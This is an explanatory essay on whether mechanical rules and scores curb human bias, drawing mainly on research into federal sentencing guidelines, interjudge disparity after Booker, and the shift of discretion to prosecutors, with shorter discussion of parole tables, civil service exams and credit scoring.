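# Rules and scores adopted to curb human bias: what sentencing guidelines, parole tables, civil service exams and credit scoring delivered

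## Three complaints about human deciders and three possible results of a rule

Officials and lenders decide who goes to prison and for how long, who gets out early, who gets a government job and who gets a loan. For about 150 years American reformers have complained that these decision-makers are arbitrary, corrupt or prejudiced. They have repeatedly proposed handing some or all of the decision to a fixed rule, a test or a statistical score. Four of these reforms have a long enough history to examine. In 1883 Congress introduced competitive examinations for federal jobs. In the early 1930s the Illinois parole board began to use a statistical table of prisoners' chances of success after release. Lenders made credit scores central to consumer lending in the last decades of the twentieth century. Federal sentencing guidelines took effect in November 1987. Under them, a judge works out a narrow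 range of months from the crime and the offender's past convictions.

People now argue that an AI judge or overseer would be more impartial than a human one, much as earlier reformers argued for rules and scores. We can test that claim against the older reforms, but only if we know which fault each rule was meant to fix, because reformers used the word "bias" for at least three different faults.

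### The complaints

Inconsistency means that similar cases end differently because different people decided them. Robert Jackson, then attorney general, objected in 1940 that an offender's punishment should not depend on the personality of the judge who happened to get the case. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) quotes his remark as the clearest statement of the complaint. Such differences can arise without dishonesty or prejudice when one judge thinks burglary is more serious than another does and both have wide discretion, the freedom to choose among the outcomes that the rules allow.

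Favouritism and corruption differ in that the official knows what the usual outcome would be and gives a better one to a friend, an ally or someone who pays. Harcourt (2003), in *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category*, recounts that researchers who went through the Illinois parole files in the late 1920s found that many held traces of lawyers hired to win a release, or of "a prominent politician at work on the case".

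Discrimination means treating people differently because of their group when the relevant facts are the same. A group gap is any difference in average outcome between groups, whatever the cause. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) found that black and Hispanic Americans had lower credit scores on average than non-Hispanic white and Asian Americans. This group gap does not by itself establish discrimination, because the law keeps race out of the scoring formula. It does amount to disparate impact, the legal term for when a neutral rule burdens one group more heavily, whether or not anyone intended it.

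These faults can occur separately, and fixing one may not fix the others. An official who drew lots would decide without favouritism or discrimination, but about as inconsistently as possible. If every judge on a bench added six months to the sentences of defendants of one race, their sentencing would be consistent but still discriminatory.

Each of the four reforms had a main complaint behind it. For the sentencing guidelines, it was inconsistency. Congress ordered them in 1984, after a campaign in which the federal judge Marvin Frankel called judges' range of choice "terrifying and intolerable". Civil service exams were a response to favouritism. The National Archives' *Pendleton Act (1883)* describes the "spoils system" that the act attacked, in which winning politicians gave government posts to their supporters. The complaints about parole in Illinois were favouritism and haste. Governor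 Len Small sold pardons and paroles by the thousand, according to a biography quoted in NBC Chicago's *The 12 Most Corrupt Public Officials In Illinois History*. In lending, the complaint was discrimination, which Congress outlawed in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, although lenders had their own reasons for wanting scores.

This sorting is rough, because critics of the judges before 1984 also complained of racial and class discrimination, and conservatives disliked sentences they considered lenient. Congress told the new Sentencing Commission to reduce "unwarranted" disparities but, as Anderson and colleagues point out, did not define "unwarranted" in the statute or its legislative history. Supporters with different grievances could therefore vote for the same bill.

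### What makes a rule mechanical

A mechanical rule turns recorded facts into a decision or score in the same way whoever applies it, by hand or by computer. The standard account of how this differs from case-by-case judgement comes from a 1954 book by the American psychologist Paul Meehl. In Meehl's terms, someone using the clinical method looks over the facts, thinks about them, perhaps talks to colleagues, and reaches a conclusion, while someone using the mechanical method puts the facts through an equation, a table or a tally.

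Actuarial prediction requires both mechanical combination and a probability calculated from past cases, by counting how often people with similar traits went on to default or reoffend. Parole tables and credit scores are actuarial in this sense. Sentencing grids and rankings by exam marks are mechanical but not actuarial, because they produce a penalty or a place in a queue rather than a forecast.

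Meehl's distinction concerns how people combine facts, not how they gather them. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe a 1941 scale for predicting which schizophrenic patients would improve after electroshock therapy. Some of its thirty items were close to objective, such as how long the psychosis had lasted, and others were interpretive, such as whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" character. Psychiatrists supplied these impressions, and the items were then combined arithmetically. The scale did much better than the psychiatric staff's own forecasts. Among patients who went into remission, it was right for 90% and the staff for 52%. A rule can therefore combine facts mechanically and still depend on human judgement in recording them, so any prejudice in those records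 goes into the score.

Accuracy is a strong argument for mechanical rules. In a 1943 study, counsellors predicted college freshmen's grades using each student's aptitude score, school record, several other tests, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. An equation that used only the aptitude score and school record predicted women's grades as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better. Grove and Meehl collected 136 comparisons of mechanical and human prediction, on subjects from medical diagnosis to business failure. The mechanical method was more accurate by a useful margin in 64 of them, roughly the difference between being right 60% and 50% of the time. The two methods were about equally accurate in another 64, and the human experts did better in 8, though in most of the studies the experts had more information than the formula. *Clinical versus mechanical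 prediction*, a fuller analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, put the mechanical method's average advantage at about 10%.

These comparisons measure how often forecasts came true, so they don't show whether rules reduce bias. A method can become more accurate while its mistakes fall more heavily on one group than before. Rules do reduce inconsistency, almost by definition, because two clerks who apply the same table to the same file get the same answer.

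### Who decides, and what the rule counts

Anderson and colleagues used three terms to keep these questions apart when they set out to measure the effect of the sentencing guidelines. Disparity is variation that comes from who decides. If a single offender went through the courts many times, with every possible combination of police officer, prosecutor, probation officer and judge, disparity would be the spread in the resulting sentences. The other two terms apply when the deciders stay the same and the offenders differ. Differences in sentences are called proportionality when they have a relevant reason, such as the harm done or a prior record, and disproportionality when they don't.

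Their own example is federal cocaine law, which punished crack far more heavily than the same weight of powder. Because every judge had to apply that difference, it is not a disparity in their sense. Whether it is proportional depends on whether the form of the drug is a good reason for a longer sentence, a question about the purpose of punishment that can't be settled with statistics on judges.

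Disparity between judges, by contrast, is measurable with few moral assumptions. In many federal districts chance determines which judge gets a case, so over time the judges' caseloads are alike and a lasting difference in their average sentences must come from the judges. For two judges the measure is

D = (harsher judge's average − more lenient judge's average) ÷ average for the district.

D measures only the first complaint. Because it is a ratio, it would stay the same if a reform doubled every sentence. It would also stay the same if both judges were equally hard on one race.

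### Reduced, relocated or entrenched

A rule meant to curb a bias can reduce it, relocate it or entrench it. The rule reduces the bias if there is less of it over the whole course of the decision, from the first official who handles the case to the final outcome. It relocates the bias if there is less at the step the rule governs but more at another step. It entrenches the bias if the rule or the data behind it contains the bias, so that officials reproduce it by following the rule.

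Each result needs different evidence. To show a reduction, researchers have to compare final outcomes for similar cases before and after the rule, and also check the neighbouring decisions. Anderson and colleagues could do only part of this, because they measured disparity among judges but not among police, prosecutors and probation officers, where they thought it likely but very hard to measure. Evidence of relocation has to come from those other officials' decisions. In their example, one prosecutor charges a defendant so that a ten-year minimum applies, while another would have handled the same defendant in a way that led to five. If such differences grow, or start to matter more, once judges are under a rule, the bias has moved.

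The best test for entrenchment is to suppose that everyone follows the rule exactly and see whether a gap between groups remains. If it does, the next step is to find which factor produces the gap and ask whether that factor deserves its weight. People can honestly disagree about the answer, as the cocaine example suggests.

In 1991 the Sentencing Commission reported that its guidelines had reduced unwarranted disparity. It had compared sentences within groups of "similar" cases, but it had used the factors in the guidelines to decide which cases were similar. As Anderson and colleagues observe, this could only confirm that sentences under the guidelines were more likely to follow the guidelines. Such a study cannot detect entrenchment, because it treats every factor in the rule as relevant.

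An invented example shows how the results can combine. Two judges, X and Y, each hear equal numbers of defendants from groups A and B, and all the defendants have done much the same thing. Judge X gives group A 24 months and group B 30. Judge Y gives them 36 and 42. The judges' averages differ by 12 months, which makes D about 36% (12 divided by the overall average of 33), and each judge gives group B 6 months more. A reformer then replaces both judges' discretion with a rule that sets the sentence at the old average for each group, 30 months for A and 36 for B. No modern rule would name the groups, so the extra 6 months would enter through some permitted fact that is more common in group B's cases. Suppose also that prosecutors file an extra charge, which adds 9 months, in a third of group B's cases. That raises group B's average by 3 months.

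| | Group A average | Group B average | Gap between judges | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges choose | 30 months | 36 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Rule sets the sentence | 30 months | 36 months | 0 | 6 months |
| Rule, with extra charges | 30 months | 39 months | 0 | 9 months |

A study of judges alone would find complete success. Over the whole process, inconsistency fell but did not disappear. Group B's defendants now get either 36 or 45 months for similar conduct, perhaps depending on which prosecutor handled the case. The sentences of two group B defendants chosen at random will differ by 4 months on average, down from 6 under the old judges. The gap between the groups grew from 6 months to 9, of which 6 are built into the rule and 3 come from the prosecutors.

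This could happen even if the prosecutors had not changed their habits. Anderson and colleagues note that before the guidelines, the judge acted last and could make up for unevenness at earlier stages or make it worse. Perhaps these prosecutors had always added charges against group B, and the judges had ignored the added charges. A judge can no longer ignore them once a rule attaches a fixed number of months to each charge.

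### Why institutions accept rules

Officials seldom enjoy losing discretion, but many have accepted it. The historian Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (first published in 1995; 2020 edition) that impersonal rules are a response to distrust. In his view, groups whose standing is secure get to use their judgement, while those that are weak or exposed to powerful critics give it up because a calculation by fixed rules is easier to defend than an opinion. He disputes the common explanation that other fields copied the use of numbers from the natural sciences, where it had succeeded. *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996) gives a short version of his argument.

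Porter's main American case is the Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways. A 1936 law required the Corps to show that a flood-control project's benefits would exceed its costs. Electricity companies and railways, which stood to lose business, sent people to congressional hearings to challenge the Corps's figures. A rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, wanted to build the same dam on the Kings River in California, and it counted benefits differently and got a different answer. That dispute lasted more than a decade. Such disputes led to uniform methods of cost-benefit analysis, which took away each agency's freedom to plan as it saw fit.

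The comparison with more secure professions supports the argument. *In Numbers We Trust* (1997), Jerome Ravetz's review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how Victorian actuaries in Britain fended off government demands for standard methods by insisting on their skill and judgement, even after serious insurance scandals. American accountants made much the same case in the 1920s and 1930s and largely lost. French state engineers, like the actuaries, kept their discretion. On Hagendijk's reading, Porter attributes this to their position as an elite within a centralised state.

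If Porter is right, a rule's acceptance is poor evidence that it reduced bias. An agency adopts the rule to quiet its critics, and they may well stop complaining whether the bias has shrunk, moved elsewhere or become part of the formula.

One objection is that people also adopt scores because they are cheap and predict well, even when no hostile critic is pressing them to. The Federal Reserve describes credit scoring as a technology that saved lenders time and money, which lenders would want whether or not anyone distrusted their loan officers. Harcourt offers a rival explanation for criminal justice too. He points to a strong desire to predict who will commit crimes, which parole boards could not act on until they had the staff and the funds. The objection seems right for lending, at least about how scoring spread. It is weaker for Illinois parole, where the same investigators who recommended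 statistical prediction had found evidence in the files that politicians were involved. Even in lending, something like Porter's mechanism appeared later, since the Federal Reserve credits standardised scores with strengthening public and private scrutiny of lenders.

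## Consistency between judges under the federal sentencing guidelines

Marvin Frankel was a federal trial judge in Manhattan when he attacked the sentencing powers that he and his colleagues held. In an article in 1972 and a book the following year, he argued that fitting each sentence to the individual offender was "prima facie at war with" equality, objectivity and consistency in law. He objected that the sentence depended on the judge, and one of his examples was draft evasion. Some judges gave the maximum sentence to men who had refused to serve on principle, while others gave them almost no prison time. Frankel did not try to settle which judges were right.

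Before November 1987, nothing in the law encouraged federal judges to sentence alike. Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback write in *Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (1999) that a judge could rely on almost any information, did not have to explain how it affected the sentence, and faced no appeal as long as the sentence was within broad statutory limits.

Frankel also helped to organise an experiment in the Second Circuit, the group of federal courts covering New York, Connecticut and Vermont. The researchers, Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge, mailed identical files on 20 defendants to 50 judges and asked what sentence each would impose. In one case the most severe judge chose 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine, and the most lenient chose 3 years. Anderson and colleagues note that the judges' answers were scattered across the whole range, so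 a few eccentrics did not account for the spread, and that longer experience did not seem to bring a judge closer to the others.

Most of the judges were about equally severe on average, but they disagreed about which defendants deserved the long sentences. If one judge gives 12 months for a fraud and 48 for a drug sale, and another gives 36 and 24, both average 30 months, but each defendant's sentence depends heavily on which judge hears the case. Hofer and colleagues call a judge's overall severity the "primary judge effect" and describe it as the tip of the iceberg. In a later simulation with 264 federal judges, overall severity explained 21% of the variance in prison terms, and disagreement about particular kinds of case explained more.

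Sentencing exercises done on paper probably exaggerate how much judges disagree. The Second Circuit judges saw no defendant and heard no lawyers, and the researchers did not tell them whether to allow for parole. A scholar who later reanalysed their answers concluded that much of the apparent disagreement came from different assumptions about how long the prisoner would actually serve.

### From a crime to a range of months

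The guidelines replaced the judge's wide discretion with a calculation. Each crime has a base offense level, and the judge adds or subtracts levels for listed facts such as the amount of money taken, injury to a victim or the defendant's role. The final level is a number from 1 to 43. Past sentences add points, which determine which of six criminal history categories the defendant falls into. The sentencing table has a row for each level and a column for each category, and each of its 258 boxes contains a range of months. Congress limited the width of a range to 25% of its lower end or six months, whichever is larger.

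Take a man who robs a bank of $4,000 with a note threatening to kill the teller, and who pleads guilty early. Under the manual in force in the years just before 2005, his sentence would have been worked out like this:

| Fact | Effect |
|---|---|
| Robbery | starts at level 20 |
| The money belonged to a bank | +2 levels |
| Threat of death | +2 levels |
| Early guilty plea ("acceptance of responsibility") | −3 levels |
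| **Offense level** | **21** |
| Earlier three-year prison term | 3 points |
| Earlier term of probation | 1 point |
| **Criminal history** | **4 points, Category III** |
| **Range in the table** | **46 to 57 months** |

The bank robbery statute by itself allowed anything from probation to 20 years. The table left the judge a choice of 11 months.

The guidelines did not remove all judgement, because judges still had to decide the facts. If the judge reads the note as menacing but not as a threat of death, the offense level drops to 19 and the range to 37 to 46 months. Hofer and colleagues describe how a judge who dislikes the prescribed sentence can choose another one first and then make the findings that produce it, which some observers call a "hidden departure".

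Judges could lawfully and openly depart from the range on two grounds. They could go below it for a defendant who had helped prosecute someone else, but only if the prosecutor asked. They could also go above or below it if they showed that the case had an unusual feature that the Sentencing Commission had not adequately considered. By the mid-1990s, according to Anderson and colleagues, judges were departing for assistance in nearly 20% of cases, up from less than 5% in 1989, and for unusual features in another 10 to 12%. Because departures were so common, judges' sentences could still differ widely even though the table's ranges were narrow.

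### Measuring judges by the luck of the draw

Anderson, Kling and Stith tested the effect of the guidelines by using courts' random assignment of cases to judges. Some clerks drew judges' names from a deck of cards, and others spun envelopes in a hopper. To verify that assignment was random, the researchers interviewed clerks and checked whether drug, fraud and violent cases were spread evenly among the judges. They kept 26 court offices that passed, with 77,201 cases filed between 1981 and 1993. Because clerks assign cases before the verdict, the researchers counted acquittals and dismissals as sentences of zero months.

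Two judges with identical habits will still have different average sentences by chance if each has sentenced only a few dozen people, so a simple comparison always finds some disparity. In 1986–87, the average raw gap between two judges in the same office was about 31% of the average sentence. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how much of the gap exceeded chance, and attributed a gap of 17% to the judges themselves. For 1988–93, the figure was 11%. In months, the expected gap fell from 4.9 to 3.9, a proportionally smaller drop because the average sentence, counting sentences without prison time as zero, rose from 29 months to 35.

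Anderson and colleagues' result held up when they compared the same judges over time and when they adjusted for the growing share of drug cases. The size of the fall is less certain. Comparisons of the same judges put the later gap between 8% and 13%, and in the most cautious comparison the fall was too small to rule out chance. The timing also makes it harder to attribute the fall to the guidelines. The old law still governed roughly half of the cases that prosecutors brought in 1988 and 1989, because the crimes predated the guidelines or because courts were still arguing over whether the guidelines were constitutional. Anderson and colleagues suspected that mandatory minimum sentences for drug crimes, which Congress enacted in 1986, had contributed substantially to the fall.

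Hofer and colleagues avoided the transition years by comparing 1984–85 with 1994–95. Two of the three researchers worked for the Sentencing Commission, which had an interest in the result. They measured the share of the variation in sentences that the judge's identity could explain. In nine cities where at least three of the same judges sat in both periods (42 judges in all), that share fell from 2.32% to 1.24%. Across 41 cities, where many of the judges changed between the two periods, it fell from 2.40% to 1.64%.

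These shares are small because the crime itself accounts for far more of the variation. When the researchers converted them into months, the improvement nearly disappeared. The typical effect of the judge fell from 7.87 months to 7.61 in the nine cities and rose from 8.89 to 9.69 in the 41 cities. This happened because sentences overall had become longer and more spread out. The nine-city figures imply that the standard deviation of all sentences, a measure of their spread, grew from about 52 months to about 68. A judge effect of the same number of months is a smaller share of that larger spread, so part of the reported gain would have appeared even if judges had not become more consistent. This problem affects the estimate by Anderson and colleagues less, because the gap they measured fell in months as well as in percentage terms.

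The results also varied by type of offence. For each type, the table gives the percentage of variation in sentences that Hofer and colleagues attributed to the judge.

| Offence | 1984–85 | 1994–95 |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 7.47 | 4.55 |
| Fraud | 6.90 | 6.34 |
| Larceny | 16.16 | 13.61* |
| Firearms | 18.08* | 14.00 |
| Robbery | 15.80 | 18.88 |
| Immigration | 5.89 | 10.36 |

*Not statistically significant.

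The judge came to matter less in drug cases, the largest group, and more in robbery and immigration cases. The share of the variation explained by the city where the court sat also rose, from 1.81% to 5.64% in the 41-city analysis. Cases are not randomly assigned to cities, so some of that increase may reflect differences in the crimes, but Hofer and colleagues called it their most troubling finding.

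Earlier studies were less favourable to the guidelines. The economist Joel Waldfogel compared judges in three districts and found that their average distance from the local norm had grown from 4.2 months to 9.9 in Connecticut and from 5.8 to 10.4 in Manhattan, with almost no change in northern California. Hofer and colleagues objected that Waldfogel's later period included many cases decided under the old law and that his measure did not account for lengthening sentences. Using their own data and measure, they found that disparity had fallen in all three districts. Abigail Payne, who also studied three districts, found small declines in two. In two of the districts, Payne found no improvement for property crimes, which, unlike drug crimes, did not carry the new mandatory minimums.

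### The objection from parole

All these comparisons of judges use the sentence announced in court. Before the guidelines, prisoners seldom served exactly that long, because the U.S. Parole Commission chose the release date using its own table, based on the offence and the prisoner's record. If one judge imposed 6 years and another 9 for the same crime, both prisoners could be released after 4 years if the parole table set that term. The Sentencing Reform Act abolished parole for crimes committed under the guidelines, so differences between judges' sentences then led to differences in time served.

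The main objection comes from the law professor Albert Alschuler, who argued in *Disparity* (2005) that if parole had evened out sentences even moderately, it had probably done more for consistency than the guidelines did. He pointed out that in the nine-city results, the guidelines had narrowed the effect of the judge by only about a week. The Sentencing Commission's 1991 evaluation examined the time offenders could expect to serve, and in most of its comparison groups it found no statistically significant reduction in variation. Hofer and colleagues had made a similar calculation for individual judges. They reported in a footnote that before the guidelines, judges had less influence over time served than over the sentences imposed, and that afterwards they had equal influence over both. But they did not publish the figures that would have shown whether the guidelines made time served more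 consistent than parole had.

Anderson and colleagues had already conceded that none of the influential studies from before the guidelines allowed for parole. They replied that announced sentences matter in themselves. Reducing the differences between them was a central aim of the Act, and at sentencing a judge states publicly, on behalf of the community, how serious the offence was. If two judges announce very different sentences for the same conduct, each sentence looks like a personal opinion, even if both offenders serve the same time.

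That is a fair defence of studying announced sentences, but it doesn't show that prisoners were treated more equally. A better answer to Alschuler is that parole could not correct a judge's choice between prison and another sentence, as Alschuler acknowledges. Before the guidelines, more than 40% of federal offenders received a sentence other than prison. If one judge imprisoned a defendant whom another judge would have put on probation, no parole board could fully undo the difference. Payne compared how often judges chose prison, and the results varied by district and type of crime. On the published evidence, the guidelines made announced sentences somewhat more consistent, but their effect on time served remains unproven.

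Alschuler also credited mandatory minimums with most or all of the measured improvement, because the judge's influence fell furthest for drugs and firearms, the crimes those minimums covered. The larceny figures make this less clear, because the judge's share fell by 2.55 percentage points there, almost as much as the 2.92 for drugs, though the later larceny estimate is too imprecise to be strong evidence. A 2005 change in the law offered a better way to separate the effect of the guidelines from that of mandatory minimums.

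### Booker and the return of discretion

In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the mandatory guidelines violated the right to a jury trial because they required judges to raise sentences based on facts that no jury had found. The Court kept the guidelines but made them advisory. Judges still had to calculate and consider the range, but no longer had to sentence within it.

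Three Supreme Court decisions in 2007 settled how much freedom judges had under the guidelines. *Rita* allowed appeal courts to presume that a sentence inside the guideline range was reasonable. *Gall* barred them from presuming that a sentence outside it was unreasonable and required them to defer to the trial judge. *Kimbrough* allowed judges to sentence outside the range solely because they disagreed with the Sentencing Commission's policy.

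If the guidelines had been keeping judges' sentences consistent, those sentences should have diverged after *Booker* made the guidelines advisory. Mandatory minimums, which might explain the earlier convergence, remained in force and so could not explain a later divergence. Yang (2014), in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, used random assignment and records on almost 400,000 defendants to show that disparity between judges had doubled. Judges appointed after *Booker* seemed less attached to the guidelines than those who had worked under the mandatory system, and Democratic appointees and women were more likely to use their new discretion.

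In the 2013 working paper behind that article, Yang calculated that a defendant assigned to a judge one standard deviation harsher than average received an extra 2.6 months before *Booker* and an extra 5.3 months after *Gall* and *Kimbrough*. If judges' averages follow a bell curve, the expected gap between two randomly chosen judges grew from about 3 months to about 6. Anderson and colleagues' estimate of that gap for 1986–87, recalculated for convicted defendants only, was 5.7 months. The samples and methods differ too much for a precise comparison, but judges under the advisory guidelines may be about as far apart in months as they were before the guidelines, when a parole board could still narrow the gap.

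Yang also describes an earlier study by Ryan Scott of ten judges in the Boston federal courthouse, which likewise found that the judge's effect on sentence length nearly doubled after *Booker*. In cases without a mandatory minimum, the average difference between the court's lenient and harsh judges reached more than two years. Some judges continued to sentence below the range about 16% of the time, as they had before *Booker*, while others did so in as many as 53% of their cases. Part of the new inconsistency therefore came from judges responding differently to the discretion *Booker* gave them.

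The increase is strong evidence that mandatory guidelines restrained judges, and it weakens the argument that mandatory minimums alone made sentences more consistent. It does not resolve the objection about parole, because both sides of the comparison lacked parole. Prosecutors may also have changed their behaviour. Yang found signs that they decided whether to seek a mandatory minimum partly according to which judge had the case.

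In a 2010 Sentencing Commission survey, 75% of judges said advisory guidelines best served the purposes of sentencing, and 3% chose the earlier mandatory version.

### How far apart judges are now

The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a research centre at Syracuse University, has published the most detailed analysis of individual judges' sentencing. TRAC's *Examining Current Federal Sentencing Practices* (2012) compared 371,826 sentences from the fiscal years 2007 to 2011. It used each judge's median sentence so that a few very long sentences would not distort the result. In 95 of 154 courthouses, the judges' medians differed by more than chance would explain. Among four judges in Dallas, the median for drug crimes ranged from 60 to 121.5 months. The study did not compare these years with earlier ones, so it does not show that *Booker* caused the differences.

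TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, an update covering 2016 to 2020, reports that judges' highest and lowest median sentences differed by at least 16 months in half of 159 courthouses. Seven courthouses had no difference. In Philadelphia, which had 23 judges, median sentences ranged from zero to 64 months.

These numbers are much larger than Yang's or Anderson and colleagues', mainly because they compare the judges at the two extremes in each courthouse rather than two typical judges. The gap between extremes tends to grow with the number of judges, and some of it is chance, since a judge needed only 50 sentences to be included. TRAC warns that differences between judges are not the same as unwarranted disparity.

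The U.S. Sentencing Commission compared the sentences that judges in 30 large cities imposed from 2005 to 2017 with the minimums that the guidelines recommended, to account for the seriousness of each judge's cases. This method misses disagreements over the guideline calculation, such as whether a robber's note was a death threat, because they change the recommended minimum too. VICE News' *Federal judges are giving out shorter sentences in 30 cities* reports that the spread between judges widened in 25 of the 30. The Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) found that differences between judges grew more slowly after 2011. Its *Inter-District Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2020) found that differences between districts also increased after *Booker* and persisted.

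Recent amendments have simplified the guidelines without making them binding again. In November 2025 the Commission removed most of the departure provisions from its manual. Judges had come to rely on them less because, since *Booker*, they could impose the same sentence by declining to follow the advisory range. In April 2026 the commissioners approved further changes, to take effect that November unless Congress objected. After checking how often judges used each of the 298 adjustments for particular features of a crime, they deleted 26 that judges rarely applied (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2026). That leaves slightly fewer facts to argue over, but the effect on consistency is unlikely to be large because the deleted provisions were seldom used. The same vote raised the dollar thresholds for economic crimes to account for inflation, the first such adjustment in more than a decade. *Sentencing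 Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the commissioners declined to act on several more far-reaching proposals.

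## Discretion that moved from judges to prosecutors

Under the federal guidelines, a sentence depended on the crime of conviction and a list of facts about it. Prosecutors chose the charges and supplied many of the facts, and no comparable rule limited them. The law professor Stephanos Bibas compared the system to a toothpaste tube, in which any leniency Congress squeezed out of the judge's end would turn up at the prosecutor's. Legal scholars call this the "hydraulic" theory, and *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity* (Starr and Rehavi, 2013) reports that it is close to a consensus among people who study sentencing.

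Discretion relocates when a rule binds one decision and thereby gives an earlier or less visible decision more power over the outcome. The person who makes the earlier decision need not gain any new freedom. Starr and Rehavi point out that federal prosecutors already had an almost unlimited choice of charges before the guidelines. The guidelines limited the judge's ability to offset a harsh charge.

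The shift of power from judges to prosecutors did not necessarily shift bias too. If prosecutors treated similar defendants alike, their new influence would make sentences harsher or milder without making them less equal. Separate evidence is needed to show whether prosecutors do treat similar defendants alike.

### From the charge to the sentence

Federal crimes overlap, so the same conduct often fits several charges. Rehavi and Starr (2014), in *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences*, give the example of a burglary in which a gun turns up in the car. The prosecutor has to decide whether the burglary was legally a "crime of violence" and whether the defendant carried the gun "during and in relation to" it. If both are true, a separate gun charge adds at least five years to the burglary sentence. If the guideline range for the burglary alone is 24 to 30 months, the gun charge raises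 the total to at least 84 months. A lenient prosecutor can "swallow the gun" and charge only the burglary.

The five years are a mandatory minimum, the shortest prison term a statute sets for a crime. Most federal crimes have none, but drug trafficking often carries one that depends on the quantity. Distributing more than a kilogram of heroin carries at least ten years, or twenty if someone dies or suffers serious injury from the drug. A prosecutor can raise the minimum further by filing notice of an earlier drug conviction. The Nation's *Can Eric Holder Reverse the 'Wheel of Misfortune'?* quotes the federal judge Mark Bennett calling prosecutors' use of these notices "stunningly arbitrary".

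A heavy charge affects the outcome even if the prosecutor later drops it. In 1978 the Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to threaten defendants with more serious charges if they refused to plead guilty. Guilty pleas made up 87% of federal convictions when the guidelines were coming into full use, and 97% in 2004. Many scholars attribute the rise to the guidelines, which let prosecutors come close to promising a particular sentence, although the mandatory minimum drug sentences of 1986 also gave prosecutors leverage.

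The Sentencing Commission foresaw part of this problem and told judges to base the guideline calculation on what the defendant had actually done, including conduct the prosecutor had not charged. But a judge who has held no trial knows mainly what the two sides choose to reveal, and plea agreements usually include an agreed version of the facts. In a 1996 survey, 8% of federal judges said they looked into the facts behind plea agreements somewhat or very often, and 25% said they never did. Testimony published by the Cato Institute describes bargaining over the amount of drugs and even whether there was a gun.

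Prosecutors also control one of the two main ways to get a sentence below a mandatory minimum, because a judge can grant the reduction for helping to convict someone else only if the prosecutor asks for it. The other way, known as the safety valve, is for drug defendants with little or no criminal record who committed no violence, led nobody and tell the government everything they know about the crime. The reduction for cooperation favours defendants with useful information, so a minor courier who knows no names may have less to offer than the dealer who hired him.

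About three quarters of the district judges and chief probation officers who answered the 1996 survey said that prosecutors had more influence over the final sentence than anyone else, including judges. These are opinions, though from people who watched sentencing every week.

### Following defendants from arrest

Most studies of racial gaps in federal sentencing compare defendants who have the same guideline range. That range already reflects the charge, the plea bargain and the agreed facts. If two burglars both carried guns and a prosecutor charges only one of them for it, such a study treats them as having committed different crimes and misses the prosecutor's unequal treatment.

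Rehavi and Starr avoided this by linking records from the marshals who log arrests, the prosecutors, the courts and the Sentencing Commission. They followed 36,659 black and white male American citizens arrested by federal authorities between 2006 and 2008 for violent, property, weapons or regulatory offences. The main sample excluded drug cases because the records of initial charges did not give the quantity of drugs. It included cases that ended without a prison term, so the comparison did not depend on who reached sentencing.

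The black men's sentences averaged 65 months and the white men's 38. The next table shows what percentage longer the black men's sentences were after the researchers controlled for various facts. Each range covers several points in the distribution, from mid-length sentences to very long ones.

| Held constant | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| Arrest offence, and whether the case had several defendants | 24 to 34% |
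| The above, plus criminal history | 13 to 16% |
| The above, plus age, education and court district | 8 to 10% |
| The above, plus whether the first charges carried a mandatory minimum | 3 to 5% |
| The first three rows, plus whether a minimum applied at sentencing | −1 to 4% |

Most of the raw gap therefore came from differences in the arrest offence, past record and place. Black men still received sentences almost 10% longer than comparable white men, and the initial charges accounted for at least half of that. The records of those charges were often ambiguous, and Rehavi and Starr assumed there was no minimum whenever they were unsure. The last row uses the judges' records, which are more complete, and there the gap nearly vanishes.

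The average white man arrested had a 7.5% chance of facing a charge with a mandatory minimum. A comparable black man had a 12.4% chance, which was about 65% higher and corresponds to odds 1.75 times as high. The gun charge contributed most to the sentencing gap. Starr and Rehavi repeat a former chief prosecutor's story about an assistant who wanted to drop that charge for a rural drug dealer because "all good ol' boys have rifles".

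Rehavi and Starr do not claim to have proved discrimination. Two crimes with the same arrest code, such as two robberies, can differ in ways that matter to a prosecutor. The gap did not change when they accounted for officers' notes about guns, drugs and child victims, or for whether the defendant was poor enough to get a publicly funded lawyer. They think bias in arrests would more likely hide unequal treatment than create it, since police who exaggerate black suspects' offences would make later harshness look justified. That is reasonable but hard to verify for federal agents. The pattern was also specific to men, as Starr found no unexplained gap between black and white women in a separate study.

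The study found a racial gap in charging, but it cannot show that the guidelines shifted the gap there from sentencing. Its data begin almost two decades after the guidelines took effect, and prosecutors may have charged black men more heavily all along. Two state studies tested directly for such a shift and found little support for it. When Minnesota adopted binding guidelines, Terance Miethe found no significant change in racial differences in charging or plea bargaining. In Ohio, John Wooldredge and colleagues found that racial differences in charge bargaining shrank after a similar reform while those in sentencing grew, the opposite of what the hydraulic theory predicts. Starr and Rehavi caution that neither study could separate the reform's effects from those of other changes at the time, and the Ohio study did not examine initial charges. There is strong evidence that power moved to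 prosecutors in the federal system, but nobody has shown that racial bias moved with it.

### Whether freeing judges widened the racial gap

*Booker* allowed the test to be run in reverse. If binding guidelines had been restraining racial bias among judges, the gap in sentences should have grown once the guidelines became advisory, and the Sentencing Commission reported that it had. Among men with similar guideline recommendations, black defendants' sentences were 5.5% longer than white defendants' just before *Booker*, 15.2% longer afterwards and 19.5% longer after the Supreme Court widened judges' freedom again in December 2007. The Commission asked Congress to strengthen the guidelines.

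In *Free at Last?* (2015), Yang found that black defendants' sentences grew by almost two months relative to white defendants' after *Booker*, about 4% of the average sentence. The gap was larger among judges appointed after the decision. Yang also found that prosecutors responded to judges' new freedom by charging black defendants with longer mandatory minimums.

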